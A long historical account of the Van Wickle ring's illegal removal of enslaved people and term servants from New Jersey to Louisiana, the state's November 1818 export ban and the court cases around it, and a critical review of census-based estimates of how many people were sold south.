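Each of the seventeen indictments concerned one person, ten from the *Mary Ann* and seven from the *Thorn*. Rozenah was one of these people, and the grand jury also indicted Nicholas Van Wickle for taking her. Nancy's newborn son, whose name the judges had left out of his mother's certificate, appears in the indictments as Joseph, "aged about ten days". Fifteen of the seventeen people were term servants, and the other two, Ann and Caroline, were slaves under twenty-one.

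None of the seventeen concerned Rachel or any other adult enslaved for life. The prosecutors evidently chose the cases in which the certificates gave the weakest defense, because a baby could not consent and a minor needed a parent's consent. For an adult, they would have had to disprove what two judges had certified. The enslaved person whose testimony might have disproved it was in Louisiana, and could not have testified against them even in New Jersey.

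Under the 1812 act, conviction on all seventeen charges could have cost Morgan $8,500 to $17,000 and sent him to prison for decades. But he had sailed on the *Thorn* before the grand jury acted, and he stayed on his plantation. The act's bond could only prevent a removal. Once Morgan was in Louisiana with the people he had taken, prosecutors lacked the kind of leverage that brought Solomon Gedney to court in Kingston.

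### The judge's public defense

In August, Van Wickle published an open letter to clear his name. He blamed the kidnapping of the boy in his kitchen on Hendry, who he said had deceived him. He denied any scheme to take people out of the state illegally and wrote that everyone who left his house for New Orleans had gone with "perfect cheerfulness".

He supported this with six affidavits sworn between 6 and 9 June. The witnesses were Voorhees, the constable; Cornelius Johnson, the Van Wickles' doctor; Samuel Willson, a neighbor; Leonard Loviland, a regular visitor; Nathaniel Culver, who had driven the stagecoach to the ship; and a man named Samuel Gordon. Their stories matched closely. Gordon and Willson both said the departure on 25 May took place "between the hours" of twelve and three. Loviland and Culver each reported no "dissenting voice" among the black people. Several witnesses mentioned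 how much liberty these people had, and three described them as rejoicing.

Drake argues that independent witnesses to the household would not have chosen the same words, and that somebody coordinated the statements or wrote them in advance. The justice of the peace who took all six might have produced some of the repetition by writing them in his own style. That explanation is less sinister, but the statements would still not independently confirm one another. The justice, Oliver Johnston, was a vestryman, or lay officer, of Van Wickle's church in Spotswood, as Johnson had been.

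Gordon, who swore that the ring's victims were happy to leave, may have been one of its suppliers. On 22 May a man of that name handed over Peter, a seventeen-year-old term servant with eleven years still to serve, to be sent to Pointe Coupee. Drake thinks he was probably the same man, which would have given Gordon a direct interest in the outcome.

The affidavits also did not address the main legal question. By Drake's account, the witnesses described life at the house and the mood of the departure but no private examinations by two judges. Johnson even confirmed the accusation that groups of black people were staying at the house. If Van Wickle had promised people wages and a passage home, they might really have sung on the road to the ship because they believed him, without having agreed to lifelong slavery in Louisiana.

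### No convictions

The state convicted no one on the June indictments. Drake first writes that juries acquitted all the accused, but later that the prosecution dropped the hearings planned for December against Morgan, Nicholas Van Wickle and Hendry. He attributes much of this outcome to the judge's certificates and affidavits. They probably helped, though Morgan's absence is a simpler explanation for why his case never came to trial. Compton failed to appear on two of the charges, and the court recorded his default.

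The diocese's biography of Van Wickle states that some of his partners were found guilty and lightly punished, but does not name them. It could be referring to later cases, such as the trial of Compton that newspapers reported in December. In that case, it would not contradict Drake, whose statement covers only the June 1818 indictments.

Van Wickle never faced a charge, as Pruszinski (2024) also notes. Listing other people as owners may have protected him, or officials may have been unwilling to prosecute a sitting judge. Prosecutors may also have needed him as a witness, since court papers show that the state subpoenaed him to testify against Hendry, James Morgan and Elsey Morgan. He remained a warden of his church until he died in 1854. Outcalt, who signed all of the ring's spring certificates, does not appear among those indicted either.

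### Identifying the victims

The papers that protected the ring are now the main way to find the people it took. The Scarlet and Black Research Center at Rutgers University has scanned the Middlesex book and indexed every name in it for its database, New Jersey Slavery Records. A guide by Denise Rompilla explains the manifest of the *Thorn* and its thirty-nine passengers. The State Archives have put the indictments, Elain's deposition and the newspaper letters online.

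Matching people across these documents is slow because clerks spelled names differently and the ages Van Wickle recorded are unreliable. The person listed as Rozenah on her certificate appears as Rozena in the indictments, and the database also lists her as Rosina. The database gives each person a permanent number so that researchers can attach any later record to the right person, and it marks the date of Rozenah's certificate as questionable.

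Descendants and local groups have joined in. The Lost Souls Memorial Project held a day of remembrance at the East Brunswick Public Library on 16 December 2018, and *The Insidiousness of Slavery* (2018), from the genealogy blog Radiant Roots, Boricua Branches, was written for the occasion. Researchers may learn more from Louisiana records than from those in New Jersey, because Morgan's plantation lasted for decades. An 1858 map of the lower Mississippi marks it as Morganzia, near land belonging to two men named Van Wickle. If Rozenah was still alive that year, she was forty and had been entitled to her freedom for nineteen years.

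## New Jersey's export ban of November 1818 and the removals made around it

On 28 October 1818, days after the Van Wickle ring's third ship had sailed from Middlesex County, 103 of the county's freeholders (landowners) petitioned the New Jersey legislature for a stricter law against taking black people out of the state. The petitioners, whom Gigantino quotes at length, argued that the legislators had meant to end slavery as fast as was practical, and to keep slaves and freeborn children under the protection of New Jersey law unless they freely agreed to leave. They blamed southern prices and the federal ban on the African trade for a demand nobody had foreseen, and wrote that the existing restraints could not stop people with such a "thirst for gain".

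By early August, opponents of the trade had formed an association against kidnapping, with James Parker as its secretary, according to a list of newspaper reports from the New Jersey State Archives. The legislature responded to the petition in eight days.

### What the act changed

Since 1788, New Jersey owners had been able to send away anyone who agreed to go. The New Jersey Legislature's *An act to prohibit the exportation of Slaves or Servants of Colour*, passed on 5 November 1818, banned selling a slave or term servant to anyone who lived outside the state or meant to take them away, even if the slave or servant agreed.

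| | Act of 1812 | Act of 1818 |
|---|---|---|
| Sale to someone from outside the state | Lawful with certified consent | Illegal |
| Who could take people away for good | Any owner | An owner who was moving away and had lived in New Jersey for five years |
| Whom they could take | Anyone who consented, with parental consent for minors | Slaves aged twenty-one or over who consented and whom the owner had held for five years |
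| Who approved | Two judges | One or two judges on consent, then the county court on the licence |
| Penalty for illegal removal | $500 to $1,000, two to four years' hard labor, or both | $1,000 to $2,000, two to four years' hard labor, or both |
| Effect on the person illegally removed | None | Freedom |

An emigrating owner had to bring two credible witnesses to the county's Court of Common Pleas to prove the five years. The presiding judge, or two other judges if he was absent, still had to question the slave in private. Jacob Klady could not have met these terms in 1817, when he bought Dinah and two others just before leaving for Louisiana, and Nicholas Van Wickle could not have met them either, since he had bought most of the ring's victims within the previous few months.

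The clause allowing emigrating owners to take people with them covered only slaves, so term servants, the oldest of whom were fourteen, could not leave New Jersey permanently. This ended the certificates in which judges recorded the consent of infants, but it could also divide families. An owner moving to Ohio could take a woman who agreed to go but had to leave her ten-year-old behind. The ban also applied to harmless moves like the one in 1815 that took five-year-old Charlotte to Pennsylvania with her freedom date unchanged.

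The legislators punished buyers more severely than sellers. Anyone who bought a person in order to export them faced the full penalty for illegal removal, while an owner who knowingly sold to such a buyer risked half the fine and one to two years in prison. In both cases, the person sold became free. An attempt to export someone also brought the full penalty and freed the person.

The freedom clause probably mattered more to owners than the larger fine. In the earlier illustration, an owner gained $416 by selling a term servant south. If he risked only the lowest fine set in 1812, the sale was profitable on average unless the authorities caught more than 83% of sellers. Under the new act, an owner who sent the servant out of the state himself and was caught faced a fine of at least $1,000. He could also lose the $600 he had received, since the buyer would want his money back if the servant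 was freed. With both losses, the break-even rate falls to 26%, even without counting prison. That figure assumes the servant was freed, which was far more likely in Pennsylvania than on a sugar plantation.

The law let a justice of the peace, sheriff or coroner seize any vessel fitted out to export slaves or term servants, along with its cargo. After a court condemned and sold it, the official who had seized it kept half of what remained after costs. A captain who unknowingly took a slave aboard without a licence committed a crime if he then let the person leave the ship outside New Jersey.

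New Jersey residents could still take slaves and term servants on journeys within the United States, but not by sea. An owner who returned without a slave or servant he had taken had six months to persuade two judges that an "unavoidable accident" was to blame. If he failed, he faced half the fine for export, and the person he had left behind was free.

The new act was weaker than the old one in one respect. Legislators repealed the 1812 rules on preventive bonds and on rewards for people who sued. They also ended the governor's power, granted by the New Jersey General Assembly in 1812, to offer up to $100 for the capture of an accused exporter. They replaced these measures with nothing similar. Because an attempt was now a crime, a witness could still go to the authorities before a removal took place, but private people no longer had a financial reason to do so.

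### The exceptions

Owners could still send away slaves whom a court had sentenced to transportation. A law of 1801 allowed that sentence only for arson, burglary, rape, highway robbery and assault with intent to murder. In 1811 Hendrick Smock asked the legislature to let him sell Catharine Mervit out of the state, because he was losing her labor while she served three years for manslaughter. The legislators refused because manslaughter was not one of the listed crimes.

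The act also exempted travellers passing through New Jersey with slaves. The New Jersey Legislature's *A supplement to the act, entitled "An act to prohibit the exportation* (February 1819) extended this exemption to people from other states living temporarily in New Jersey. It set no limit on how long a temporary residence could last, whereas Pennsylvania gave visitors six months.

The legislature made more exceptions on 3 November 1820. It allowed the governor to authorize an owner to send a convicted slave out of the state, according to the New Jersey Digital Legal Library. It also passed a private act permitting the Reverend John Boyd to take away several named people of color. Boyd had petitioned to take his slaves to New York, where slavery was due to end in 1827, so his request was less alarming than a planter's would have been. His case also shows that an owner who could not meet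 the ban's terms might ask the legislature to waive them.

### Buying before the vote

Much of the buying that autumn was for John Marsh, a native of Rahway, New Jersey, and his New York partner, William Stone. They had bought a sugar plantation at Petite Anse, about 150 miles west of New Orleans, and their agents signed up black New Yorkers for paid work there. They also wanted slaves from New Jersey. Their agents included Lewis Compton, who had supplied people to the Van Wickle ring, and William Raburgh, an Alabama dealer whose name clerks and newspapers also spelled Raborg and Rayburgh.

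On 6 October Compton obtained a certificate from judges Jacob Van Wickle and John Smith for a twenty-two-year-old man named Cain, who supposedly agreed to serve Stone in Louisiana for life. Drake notes that nine days later Compton obtained certificates for Sam and Elijah, whose new master was to be Allen Reynolds of Palmira, Mississippi.

Gigantino describes Marsh's agents as racing to finish before the bill passed. That fits Raburgh better than Compton. Raburgh got his permission on 2 November, five days after the petition arrived and three days before the vote. Compton's certificates predate the petition by two to three weeks, so the bill itself may not have prompted them. But newspapers had been attacking the trade since June, so a dealer could see that the law was likely to change.

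The county clerk, William Deare, went on handling the old certificates after the act under which judges had issued them ended. He entered Cain's in the county's book on 29 December, almost eight weeks later, according to New Jersey Slavery Records' *1818-10-06 Removal*. This was just within the act's three-month limit for filing, and he or Compton must have thought the document still had some use.

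### Compton's journey through Pennsylvania

Compton decided that a ship would attract too much attention. Gigantino writes that Compton left Perth Amboy on 25 October and travelled overland with four people, whom Judge Van Wickle had examined. Two other agents came with four more. Officials at Reading, Pennsylvania, arrested the white men and took all eight black people into custody.

Their names survive because New Jersey later prosecuted Compton. Lewis Golden said in a deposition that he had taken George, Violet, Harry and Charles from Perth Amboy to the Delaware River, so these were probably Compton's four. Charles Querman and Violet were husband and wife. William Wayne, a Philadelphian, swore that he had seen Compton at Lebanon, Pennsylvania, with Samuel, Henry, Charles, George, Elijah, Phebe, Violet and Mary. Henry must be the Harry in Golden's deposition. Samuel and Elijah are very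 likely the two men Compton had certified for Mississippi, although Drake treated their certificates as unconnected with the ring's prosecutions.

By mid-November newspapers as far away as Virginia were warning readers about the New Jersey trade. The *Alexandria Gazette* urged people to examine every group of slaves passing through the state until they found the one from New Jersey. The genealogy blog Radiant Roots, Boricua Branches dates the Pennsylvania court proceedings to 13–17 November. It lists Charles Morgan among the accused, but this is doubtful because he had sailed for Louisiana in May.

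The court at Lebanon convicted Compton of unlawfully detaining the people he had brought from New Jersey, and the judge freed them. The Episcopal diocese may be referring to this conviction when it says that courts lightly punished some of Van Wickle's partners. Pennsylvania's allowance for visitors was still in force, so crossing the state with slaves was not illegal in itself. Newark's *Centinel of Freedom* reported that Compton had taken these people out of New Jersey "after the passage of the late law". If the newspaper was right, the court probably relied on New Jersey's new act.

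The judge put the freed people in the care of Wayne and Thomas Shipley, two members of the Pennsylvania Abolition Society. Compton followed them to Philadelphia and tried to have them locked up again, and the authorities there arrested him for false imprisonment. But Pennsylvania officials then sent the freed people back to New Jersey, where Compton sued for them, arguing that he had obtained their consent before the new act applied. The courts returned four people to him, and he took them to Marsh's plantation, where they spent the rest of their lives as slaves.

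Compton may have been so persistent because he was short of money. Creditors were suing him for $600 and $300 in the spring of 1819, and selling four people in Louisiana for several hundred dollars each would have more than covered both debts.

### Raburgh and the Wilsons

Raburgh bought ten slaves and one term servant, mostly in Somerset County, from eight owners, including Compton. Thomas Logan, a farmer in Bridgewater, sold him thirty-three-year-old Walter Wilson, Walter's wife Jane, and a woman named Hannah. Both women were twenty-one. Logan knew that Raburgh meant to take them to Alabama.

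Raburgh set out from Somerville with the Wilsons, Hannah and a man named Jack. They crossed into Pennsylvania on 7 November, two days after the act passed. The act set no later starting date. He may not have known its exact terms, because the New Brunswick newspaper did not print them until 12 November, but his timing suggests he knew a ban was coming.

He took the same road as Compton, with the same result. Officials arrested him near Reading and took the group to Lebanon, where the court freed all four. They too ended up back in New Jersey. By 22 December Raburgh had seized three of them and put them in the jail at Somerville. The authorities there arrested him and set bail at $3,000.

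Gigantino writes that Raburgh then defeated a petition for habeas corpus on behalf of Walter and Jane, but the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *State v. Raborg* (February 1819) shows that he avoided arguing about the Wilsons' freedom at all. The court had ordered him to produce Walter Wilson and the others, and he neither appeared nor replied. A lawyer warned the judges that Raburgh planned to leave the state with them and asked for his arrest. The judges refused at first because they had too little proof that he had received the writ, but they ordered his arrest for contempt once William Hoagland swore that it had reached him.

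The order came too late or had no effect. Raburgh took all four people from the jail in New Brunswick, where he had been keeping them, to New York harbor on the sloop *Lydia*. He planned to put them on a ship for Alabama.

### Jane Wilson before Mayor Colden

New York had its own export ban, so Raburgh needed a reason for taking slaves out of the city. He went to Henry Brockholst Livingston, a justice of the United States Supreme Court who was hearing cases in New York, and told him that Jane Wilson was a runaway. Under the federal fugitive slave law, an owner who proved such a claim could get a certificate to take the person back to the state they had fled, and Livingston gave Raburgh one.

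In March 1819 the New York Manumission Society asked the mayor, Cadwallader Colden, for a writ of habeas corpus on Jane's behalf. Raburgh obeyed this writ and appeared with her in April. He objected to Colden judging the case because Colden was also the society's president. Colden replied that the society served the common cause of humanity, and that everyone had a moral duty to support its aims, whether or not they were members. This did not rebut the charge of bias, though Raburgh could still appeal.

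Raburgh's main argument was that Livingston's certificate was "conclusive on the subject" and that the mayor could inquire no further. Colden replied that a single magistrate, sitting without a jury, could not finally decide whether someone was a slave. He thought Congress could not constitutionally give any magistrate that power. Colden was also a single magistrate sitting without a jury, and he acknowledged that his own decision was not final.

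A narrower reply could be that the certificate allowed Raburgh at most to take Jane back to New Jersey, and he was going to Alabama. She had also come to New York on a sloop with Raburgh, which suggests that she had not run away. Colden hinted that Raburgh had misled Livingston.

The remaining question was which New Jersey law applied. Raburgh argued that the 1812 act still governed Jane's removal, because he had begun the process before the new act passed by obtaining permission on 2 November. The society argued that Jane was free because she had left New Jersey on 7 November, when the new act was in force. Colden agreed with the society and ordered that Jane could go anywhere in the city she thought she would be safe.

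Gigantino gives most of the credit to the Manumission Society, which found Jane in time and brought her case. He does not say what happened to Walter, Jack and Hannah.

### Did the earlier permission still count?

Compton and Raburgh had made the same argument. New Jersey courts accepted it, or at least granted Compton's request, but Colden rejected it.

The wording of the act favors Colden. The legislators provided that no slave or servant "shall hereafter be removed" except on the new terms, so the date that matters is when the person left, not when a judge signed the certificate. They also considered unfinished business under the 1812 act, but preserved only prosecutions for offences against it. Since they did not protect certificates already issued, the natural reading is that any unused certificate lost its force on 5 November.

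Raburgh's side could argue that the law treated him unfairly. He had paid for the Wilsons while the purchase was lawful, and two judges had approved their removal. The legislature then made the purchase almost worthless to him, because a dealer from Alabama could never meet the five-year rule. This is a poor reason to keep Jane Wilson enslaved for life in Alabama, though it would be a good reason not to imprison him for leaving two days late. Colden had to decide only whether she was free. A certificate of consent was also supposed to record her wishes, and by April 1819 she was in court opposing the move.

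The two outcomes could be consistent if Compton really left on 25 October, because his first removal would then have been complete before the act existed and the four people would have had no claim to freedom under it. But the State Archives date the journey to November, and the *Centinel* placed it after the act. Compton's own argument also suggests that he left after the act, since he would hardly have needed to rely on an old permission if he had already left the state when the law changed.

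Even the earlier date would not have covered Compton's second removal of the four people from New Jersey, which came after the courts had returned them and months after the act had passed. He could not have qualified for a licence to take them to Marsh's plantation, so only the old certificates could have made this removal lawful. If those certificates were still valid, an owner could have kept one for years and used it whenever prices rose. The legislators can hardly have intended that, but they could have prevented the dispute by adding a sentence that cancelled unused certificates.

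New Jersey prosecutors charged Compton with taking seven of the eight people into Pennsylvania, and charged Gozen Ryerss De Hart and Richard Adams with helping him. Wayne, who had looked after the freed people, gave a deposition for the case on 11 June 1819. According to Gigantino, no jury convicted Compton of any of the removals for which he stood trial in New Jersey.

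## How many people were sold south

Peter's recovery and the Van Wickle indictments show that owners and dealers sent people south illegally, but little about how many. Estimates for New York alone run from about 1,000 people to nearly 20,000. No official kept a tally, and New York had restricted sales out of the state since 1788, so sellers had good reason to avoid leaving records. Historians have therefore worked from the federal census. They estimate how many slaves a state should have had in a given year, subtract the number counted, and try to explain the difference.

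### Goldin's 19,205

Goldin did this for New York in a footnote to her 1973 paper. The census counted 20,343 slaves in the state in 1800. She assumed that births would outnumber deaths by enough to raise that figure by 20% every ten years, so that by 1820 there should have been

20,343 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 29,294

The 1820 census counted 10,088 enslaved people in New York, 19,205 fewer than Goldin expected. She reasoned that owners had freed the missing people, abandoned them as children or smuggled them south, but she did not estimate the size of each group. The same method gave a shortfall of about 5,000 for the 1790s, which she attributed partly to owners who anticipated the 1799 act.

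Her evidence of smuggling was McManus's figure of £40 profit per person, which shows that owners had a motive to smuggle people but not how often they did so.

William Freehling, a historian of the antebellum South, repeated a more dramatic claim, which he credited only to "one historian", that twice as many enslaved New Yorkers were sold south as were freed. The ratio may well come from the same census arithmetic. Goldin's 19,205 missing people are almost twice the 10,088 people still listed as slaves in the 1820 census, a figure that might be taken for the number New York freed in 1827. If so, the estimate counts every missing person as sold, including all those whose owners had already freed them.

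### The children the law had freed

Most of Goldin's gap comes from a mistaken assumption about births. Her calculation lets the slave population grow for twenty years, but under the 1799 act every child born in New York after 4 July 1799 was legally free. With no births to replace the people who died, the number enslaved for life could only fall. If a fifth of them died in each decade, the number left in 1820 would have been

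20,343 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 13,020

That is only 2,932 more than the census counted. The other 16,300 or so of Goldin's missing people were children who were never legally slaves. Most of them were probably still in New York, working for their mothers' owners.

The death rate of 20% is an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Share who died each decade | Still alive in 1820 | Left to explain |
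|---|---|---|
| 15% | 14,698 | 4,610 |
| 20% | 13,020 | 2,932 |
| 25% | 11,443 | 1,355 |
| 30% | 9,968 | None |

A Montclair State University history of black life in New Jersey after 1804 puts life expectancy at not much above forty. In a stable population, that means about 2.5% of people died each year, or 22% over a decade, which would leave roughly 2,200 New Yorkers unaccounted for. But unlike a stable population, the people counted in 1800 had no newborns among them after the first year, which lowered their death rate, and they aged as a group, which raised it.

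### Whom the census takers called slaves

The calculation also assumes that everyone listed as a slave in the 1820 census was enslaved for life. Vivienne Kruger's 1985 dissertation on enslaved families in New York, part of which is online as *Transition to Freedom* (2007), shows that some were not. By 1820 no black child under fourteen who had been born in the state could legally be a slave, but census takers in the six southern counties listed 16.6% of black children that age as slaves. Only Westchester's census takers listed them all as free.

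Older term servants, who were up to twenty-one in 1820, are harder to find because the census grouped people aged fourteen to twenty-six together. Its totals do not show how many of the slaves in that group were really term servants. The number could be large, judging by Richmond County (Staten Island), where the slave count rose by 21.7% between 1810 and 1820 and by another 31.2% by 1825. Nobody born in the state in those years was legally a slave, so either owners were buying people from other counties or census takers were listing more and more term servants as slaves. Kruger, however, took the increase as a sign that slavery was flourishing on the island.

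Some census takers counted black people bound for fixed terms as free. John Peter De Lancey of Mamaroneck, in Westchester, had nine slaves in the 1800 census. From 1803 he bought people only for fixed terms, including a boy named Lewis in 1806 for twelve years and a boy named Mike in 1809 for five years and eight months. The 1810 census listed eleven free black people in his household and no slaves, though he still had a legal right to the labor of people he had bought.

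The 1830 census appears to have misrecorded the status of one New Jersey family. Hannah Thomson of Hardwick had freed Rufus and Ann Johnson in 1828, and their four children were term servants. Gigantino compared the family's papers with the census entry for Thomson's household. The entry appears to list the parents and daughters as slaves and the sons as free, although Thomson had freed the parents and all four children had the same legal status.

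Mistakes of this kind continued in New York after slavery had ended there. The official count for 1830 was 76 slaves. Michael Douma, a historian at Georgetown University, checked the original returns and reports in *Complications in the New York slave count after 1827 (census of 1830)* (2020) that census takers in New York City had entered free black women in the column for slaves and moved them when adding up the totals. One had crossed out an entry and written "free" beside it. In Montgomery County, at least four of the people listed as slaves were under ten, and Douma suspects that they were bound children. He reduces the state's total to between 38 and 51.

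If some of the 10,088 people counted as slaves in New York in 1820 were term servants, fewer people enslaved for life remained in the state, and the calculation above understates how many are unaccounted for. In New Jersey, 1,452 of the 7,557 slaves in the 1820 census, or 19%, were under fourteen. If New York's share was the same, about 1,940 of the people in its count were children whom the law had declared free. The number left to explain would then rise from about 2,900 to about 4,900, which is still only a quarter of Goldin's figure.

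### How many were freed or escaped

Kruger believes manumission explains nearly all of the decline. She argues that a law of 1785, which made it much cheaper for owners to free healthy adults, led them to free more than 85% of the slaves in the six southern counties by 1827. But her percentage is the share of black people the census listed as free. Sales to the South would also have raised that share, and it includes children born free under the 1799 act.

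The documents she found are better evidence. They record 2,045 manumissions in the six counties between 1785 and 1831, 1,837 by deed and 208 by will. These counties had 9,447 slaves in 1790, so the surviving papers account for little more than a fifth of that number. Many papers have presumably disappeared. Owners had a strong reason to document manumissions, because anyone who freed a slave without a certificate from the overseers of the poor remained liable for that person's support.

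Of the 1,837 deeds, 1,343 date from 1800 to 1819, the period of Goldin's calculation. Some of these deeds freed children who were already term servants, and some of the adults they freed would have died before 1820 anyway. But Kruger's search left out the rest of the state, including all of the Hudson Valley north of Westchester.

Others escaped. In the introduction to his book on slavery in Dutch New York, Douma (2024) estimates that by the 1790s at least one in every 500 Dutch-speaking slaves ran away each year. If that rate held for all enslaved New Yorkers, about 600 people ran away over the twenty years to 1820. Owners recaptured some of them, but the total could be higher because Douma's rate is a minimum.

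Subtracting the 1,343 deeds and the 600 escapes leaves between about 1,000 and 2,900 people unaccounted for, depending on how many term servants the 1820 census counted as slaves. Some of them must have gained their freedom in counties that Kruger did not search. But the range covers only people enslaved for life, so a term servant like Peter, who was never legally a slave, could disappear to Alabama without affecting it.

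### Douma's revision

Douma (2024) studied the same question with much more data. In *Sold South?*, the fifth chapter of the book, he concludes that New York owners sold between 1,000 and 5,000 people south, or 5% to 25% of the number enslaved in the state in 1800. The errors he wants to correct, listed in the introduction, include the beliefs that owners sold "tens of thousands" and that New York freed 10,000 slaves in 1827.

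His estimate relies on four kinds of evidence. He considers the most important to be a correct reading of the 1799 act and how it affected the count of children. He also uses common death rates to estimate how many people would have survived from one census to the next.

The third is undercounting. If the 1820 census takers missed one slave in twenty, for example, about 530 of the missing people were still in New York. An undercount in 1800 would raise the number missing, because the state would have started with more people than the census recorded.

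The fourth is the changing balance of men and women in New York's black population. Planters paid most for young field hands, so a trade that took more men than women would have left a shortage of men. But this evidence is hard to interpret, because young men were also the most likely to run away. Montclair State University cites findings by the historian Graham Hodges that black men outnumbered women in rural New Jersey, while women outnumbered men in the towns. A county could therefore have lost young men or young women because they moved within the region, not because they were sold south.

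Kruger's figures by age and sex are consistent with a limited trade. In the six southern counties in 1820, 77.4% of men and boys aged fourteen to twenty-six were free, the lowest share of any group, compared with 91% of women aged twenty-six to forty-five. In Kings County, now Brooklyn, the share of young women who were free was 21 percentage points higher than the share of young men. Many farmers there were evidently keeping the workers southern traders would have wanted most. However, the figures cover only people who stayed, so they cannot show how many young men had already gone.

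Douma finds that a disproportionate number of the people sold came from Long Island and Manhattan. He points out that slavery was still profitable on Hudson Valley farms, while demand for slaves in urban areas had fallen. Owners in the city also lived beside the country's busiest port. In Suffolk County, at the eastern end of Long Island, the number of slaves fell by 53.9% between 1800 and 1810, although Kruger attributes this to manumission.

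The historian Shane White had written that it was "impossible to even guess" how many black New Yorkers kidnappers and illegal sellers had sent south. Douma gives an estimate, but the top of his range is five times the bottom, which suggests that White was partly right. The rough calculation above falls within the same range, but it doesn't independently confirm Douma's estimate because it uses the same censuses and depends on an assumed death rate. Even so, Goldin's 19,205 cannot be the number sold, and an estimate in the low thousands fits the evidence best.

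Early reviewers have not tested Douma's range. Fabend and Singer both reviewed the book under its own title, *The Slow Death of Slavery in Dutch New York*. Fabend counts the "tens of thousands" claim among the most important that Douma challenges, and objects only that many churchgoing Dutch New Yorkers were more troubled by slavery than Douma allows. Singer, in a shorter review, expects the book to change how historians write about northern slavery but does not discuss the number sold.

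### New Jersey's slow growth

The debate over New Jersey has centered on the total black population, free and enslaved, which changes when people are taken out of the state but not when they are freed. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman noticed that between 1810 and 1820 the number of slaves fell sharply while the total black population grew only slowly. They concluded that owners had sent many people away. They thought the trade grew after 1811, when the state had stopped paying owners to keep the children they had formally abandoned and prices for enslaved people were rising in the South.

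Hodges disagreed, arguing that New Jersey farmers freed the very young and the old but kept the workers whom Louisiana planters wanted. In Monmouth County in 1820, slaves aged fourteen to twenty-six outnumbered free black people of that age by almost three to one. Gigantino replied that by 1830, when the same people were ten years older, 262 were free and only 97 were slaves, so owners must have freed or sold many of them. The 1830 figures are compatible with both views. They show that many people in this group had become free, but sales could account for part of the fall in the number of slaves.

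Free people were leaving New Jersey for Philadelphia and New York City, which could also explain the slow growth. Gigantino therefore combined the black populations of New Jersey, New York, Pennsylvania and Connecticut, so that anyone who moved between them stayed in the total.

| Census | Black population, New Jersey | Growth | Enslaved, New Jersey | Black population, four states | Growth | Enslaved, four states |
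|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 16,824 | | 12,422 | 70,362 | | 35,692 |
| 1810 | 18,694 | 11% | 10,851 | 89,094 | 27% | 26,973 |
| 1820 | 20,017 | 7% | 7,557 | 97,764 | 10% | 17,953 |
| 1830 | 20,557 | 3% | 2,254 | 111,907 | 14% | 2,757 |

Growth across the four states did slow between 1810 and 1820, the decade of the Van Wickle ring. Gigantino notes that the number of slaves fell by 9,020 in those years while the total black population rose by 8,670. He infers that some slaves had left the North because the difference is only 350, before allowing for natural increase. But the two figures are close by coincidence. Freeing a slave doesn't change the total black population, so there is no reason to expect that total to rise by as much as the number of slaves falls.

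A better test compares the 1820 census with the black population the four states would have had if nobody had left. At Goldin's growth rate of 20% for the decade, that population would have reached about 106,900, or 9,100 more than the census found. At the 14% recorded for the following decade, the shortfall is only about 4,200.

Both shortfalls are probably too large, because the 1810 count appears to include a serious error. In Washington County, New York, near the Vermont border, the census recorded 119 free people who were not white in 1800 and 2,815 in 1810, but a state census recorded 301 in 1814. The writer Lloyd Stewart believes that black workers came to harvest flax and left when the economy collapsed. Douma (2019), in *Where did 2,500 missing African Americans go?*, found no place that had lost enough people to supply such a migration, and little trace of it outside the census.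 He leans toward the view that the census taker, Christian Seekrider, misunderstood the categories.

Without those 2,500 people, growth between 1810 and 1820 rises from 10% to 13%, and the shortfall drops to about 6,100 at the higher assumed rate and 1,400 at the lower. This is still an estimate of everyone missing from the four states, including free people who had moved to Ohio or Massachusetts as well as those sold south. People who escaped or moved to the four states from the South would have hidden some of the losses.

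New Jersey's population figures are weaker evidence of a large trade than Fogel and Engerman supposed. The state's black population grew most slowly in the 1820s, after the export ban, when sales to the South should have been falling. From 1820 to 1840 it grew by 8%, compared with 27% in New York and 58% in Pennsylvania, according to the historian Giles Wright, cited by Montclair State University. Migration to New York City and Philadelphia is the most likely reason for the slow growth, and it could also have slowed growth before 1820.

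Counting only people enslaved for life gives a rough limit for New Jersey. If a fifth of the 10,851 slaves counted in 1810 died over the next ten years, about 8,680 would have been alive in 1820, or 1,100 more than the census found. If the 1,452 children in the 1820 slave count were all term servants, the gap grows to about 2,600. That figure is too high, because the 1810 count must have included some term servants as well. The gap also includes people who were freed or escaped, so sales to the South probably took at most several hundred to 2,000 people enslaved for life in that decade.

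Gigantino agrees with Fogel and Engerman that owners sold slaves south, but warns that the census cannot show how many. The names of some victims survive, so the case for the trade's existence does not depend on the census.

### Removals on record

The NY Slavery Records Index's *Born in NY* lists 32 people born in New York who appear in Louisiana sale records. The records come from a database of more than 100,000 transactions between 1719 and about 1820. One of the 32 was Charlotte, a 33-year-old cook and laundress whom Marie Dumon sold in New Orleans in July 1809 for $550. The record does not show how she got there, and she may have come with an owner who moved.

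Another was Prince, a sixteen-year-old term servant. In May 1818 Stephen Henderson, the executor of a man named Hackley, transferred Prince's services to Peter Baron Boisfontaine in New Orleans. The notary recorded that Prince was born in New York on 18 October 1801 and that under New York law he would be free on his twenty-eighth birthday, eleven years and five months later. Boisfontaine had therefore formally agreed to buy a limited term. Nobody knows whether he freed Prince in 1829.

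These records surely miss most of the New Yorkers sold in Louisiana. Sellers did not always state where a person was born, and some lied. James Dailley's owner, from Woodbury, New Jersey, sold him to Patrick Pickard, who took the boy down the Ohio and Mississippi rivers and sold him to a Louisiana planter. Pickard pretended that Dailley had grown up in Virginia, so a search of Louisiana sale records for people from New Jersey would not find him.

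Most records in New York concern removals that somebody tried to stop. In August 1801 more than two hundred black New Yorkers fought the night watch outside the house of a woman who planned to take her slaves to Virginia, according to the NY Slavery Records Index's *Gradual Emancipation*. The authorities arrested twenty-three of them and jailed each for sixty days. The following year, Kruger reports, Henry Mortisen of Flatbush, in Kings County, sold a man named Cato, his wife and their four children to John McCullin of Georgia. McCullin hid the family in New York City and tried to get them onto a schooner, but the Manumission Society freed all six.

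New Jersey has more paperwork because its law required certificates. Gigantino counted 121 surviving petitions to remove slaves from the state between 1810 and 1820. None come from Bergen County, which had more slaves than any other county. Some were for moves to other northern states, and others were for moves to Georgia or Virginia. One was for Molly, aged twenty-eight, whom Henry Van Pelt sold to John Monfort of Georgia for ten years. Her sons Aaron and Theodore, aged four and one, went with her and were to serve until they were twenty-five.

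The 121 petitions and the Van Wickle ring's victims, at least 137 people, add up to about 260. That total counts some people twice, because the ring obtained certificates for many of its victims, though a petition could also cover more than one person. The documented cases of people leaving the two states in this way therefore number a few hundred at most, and not all of those people went south. The estimates in the thousands depend on the census.

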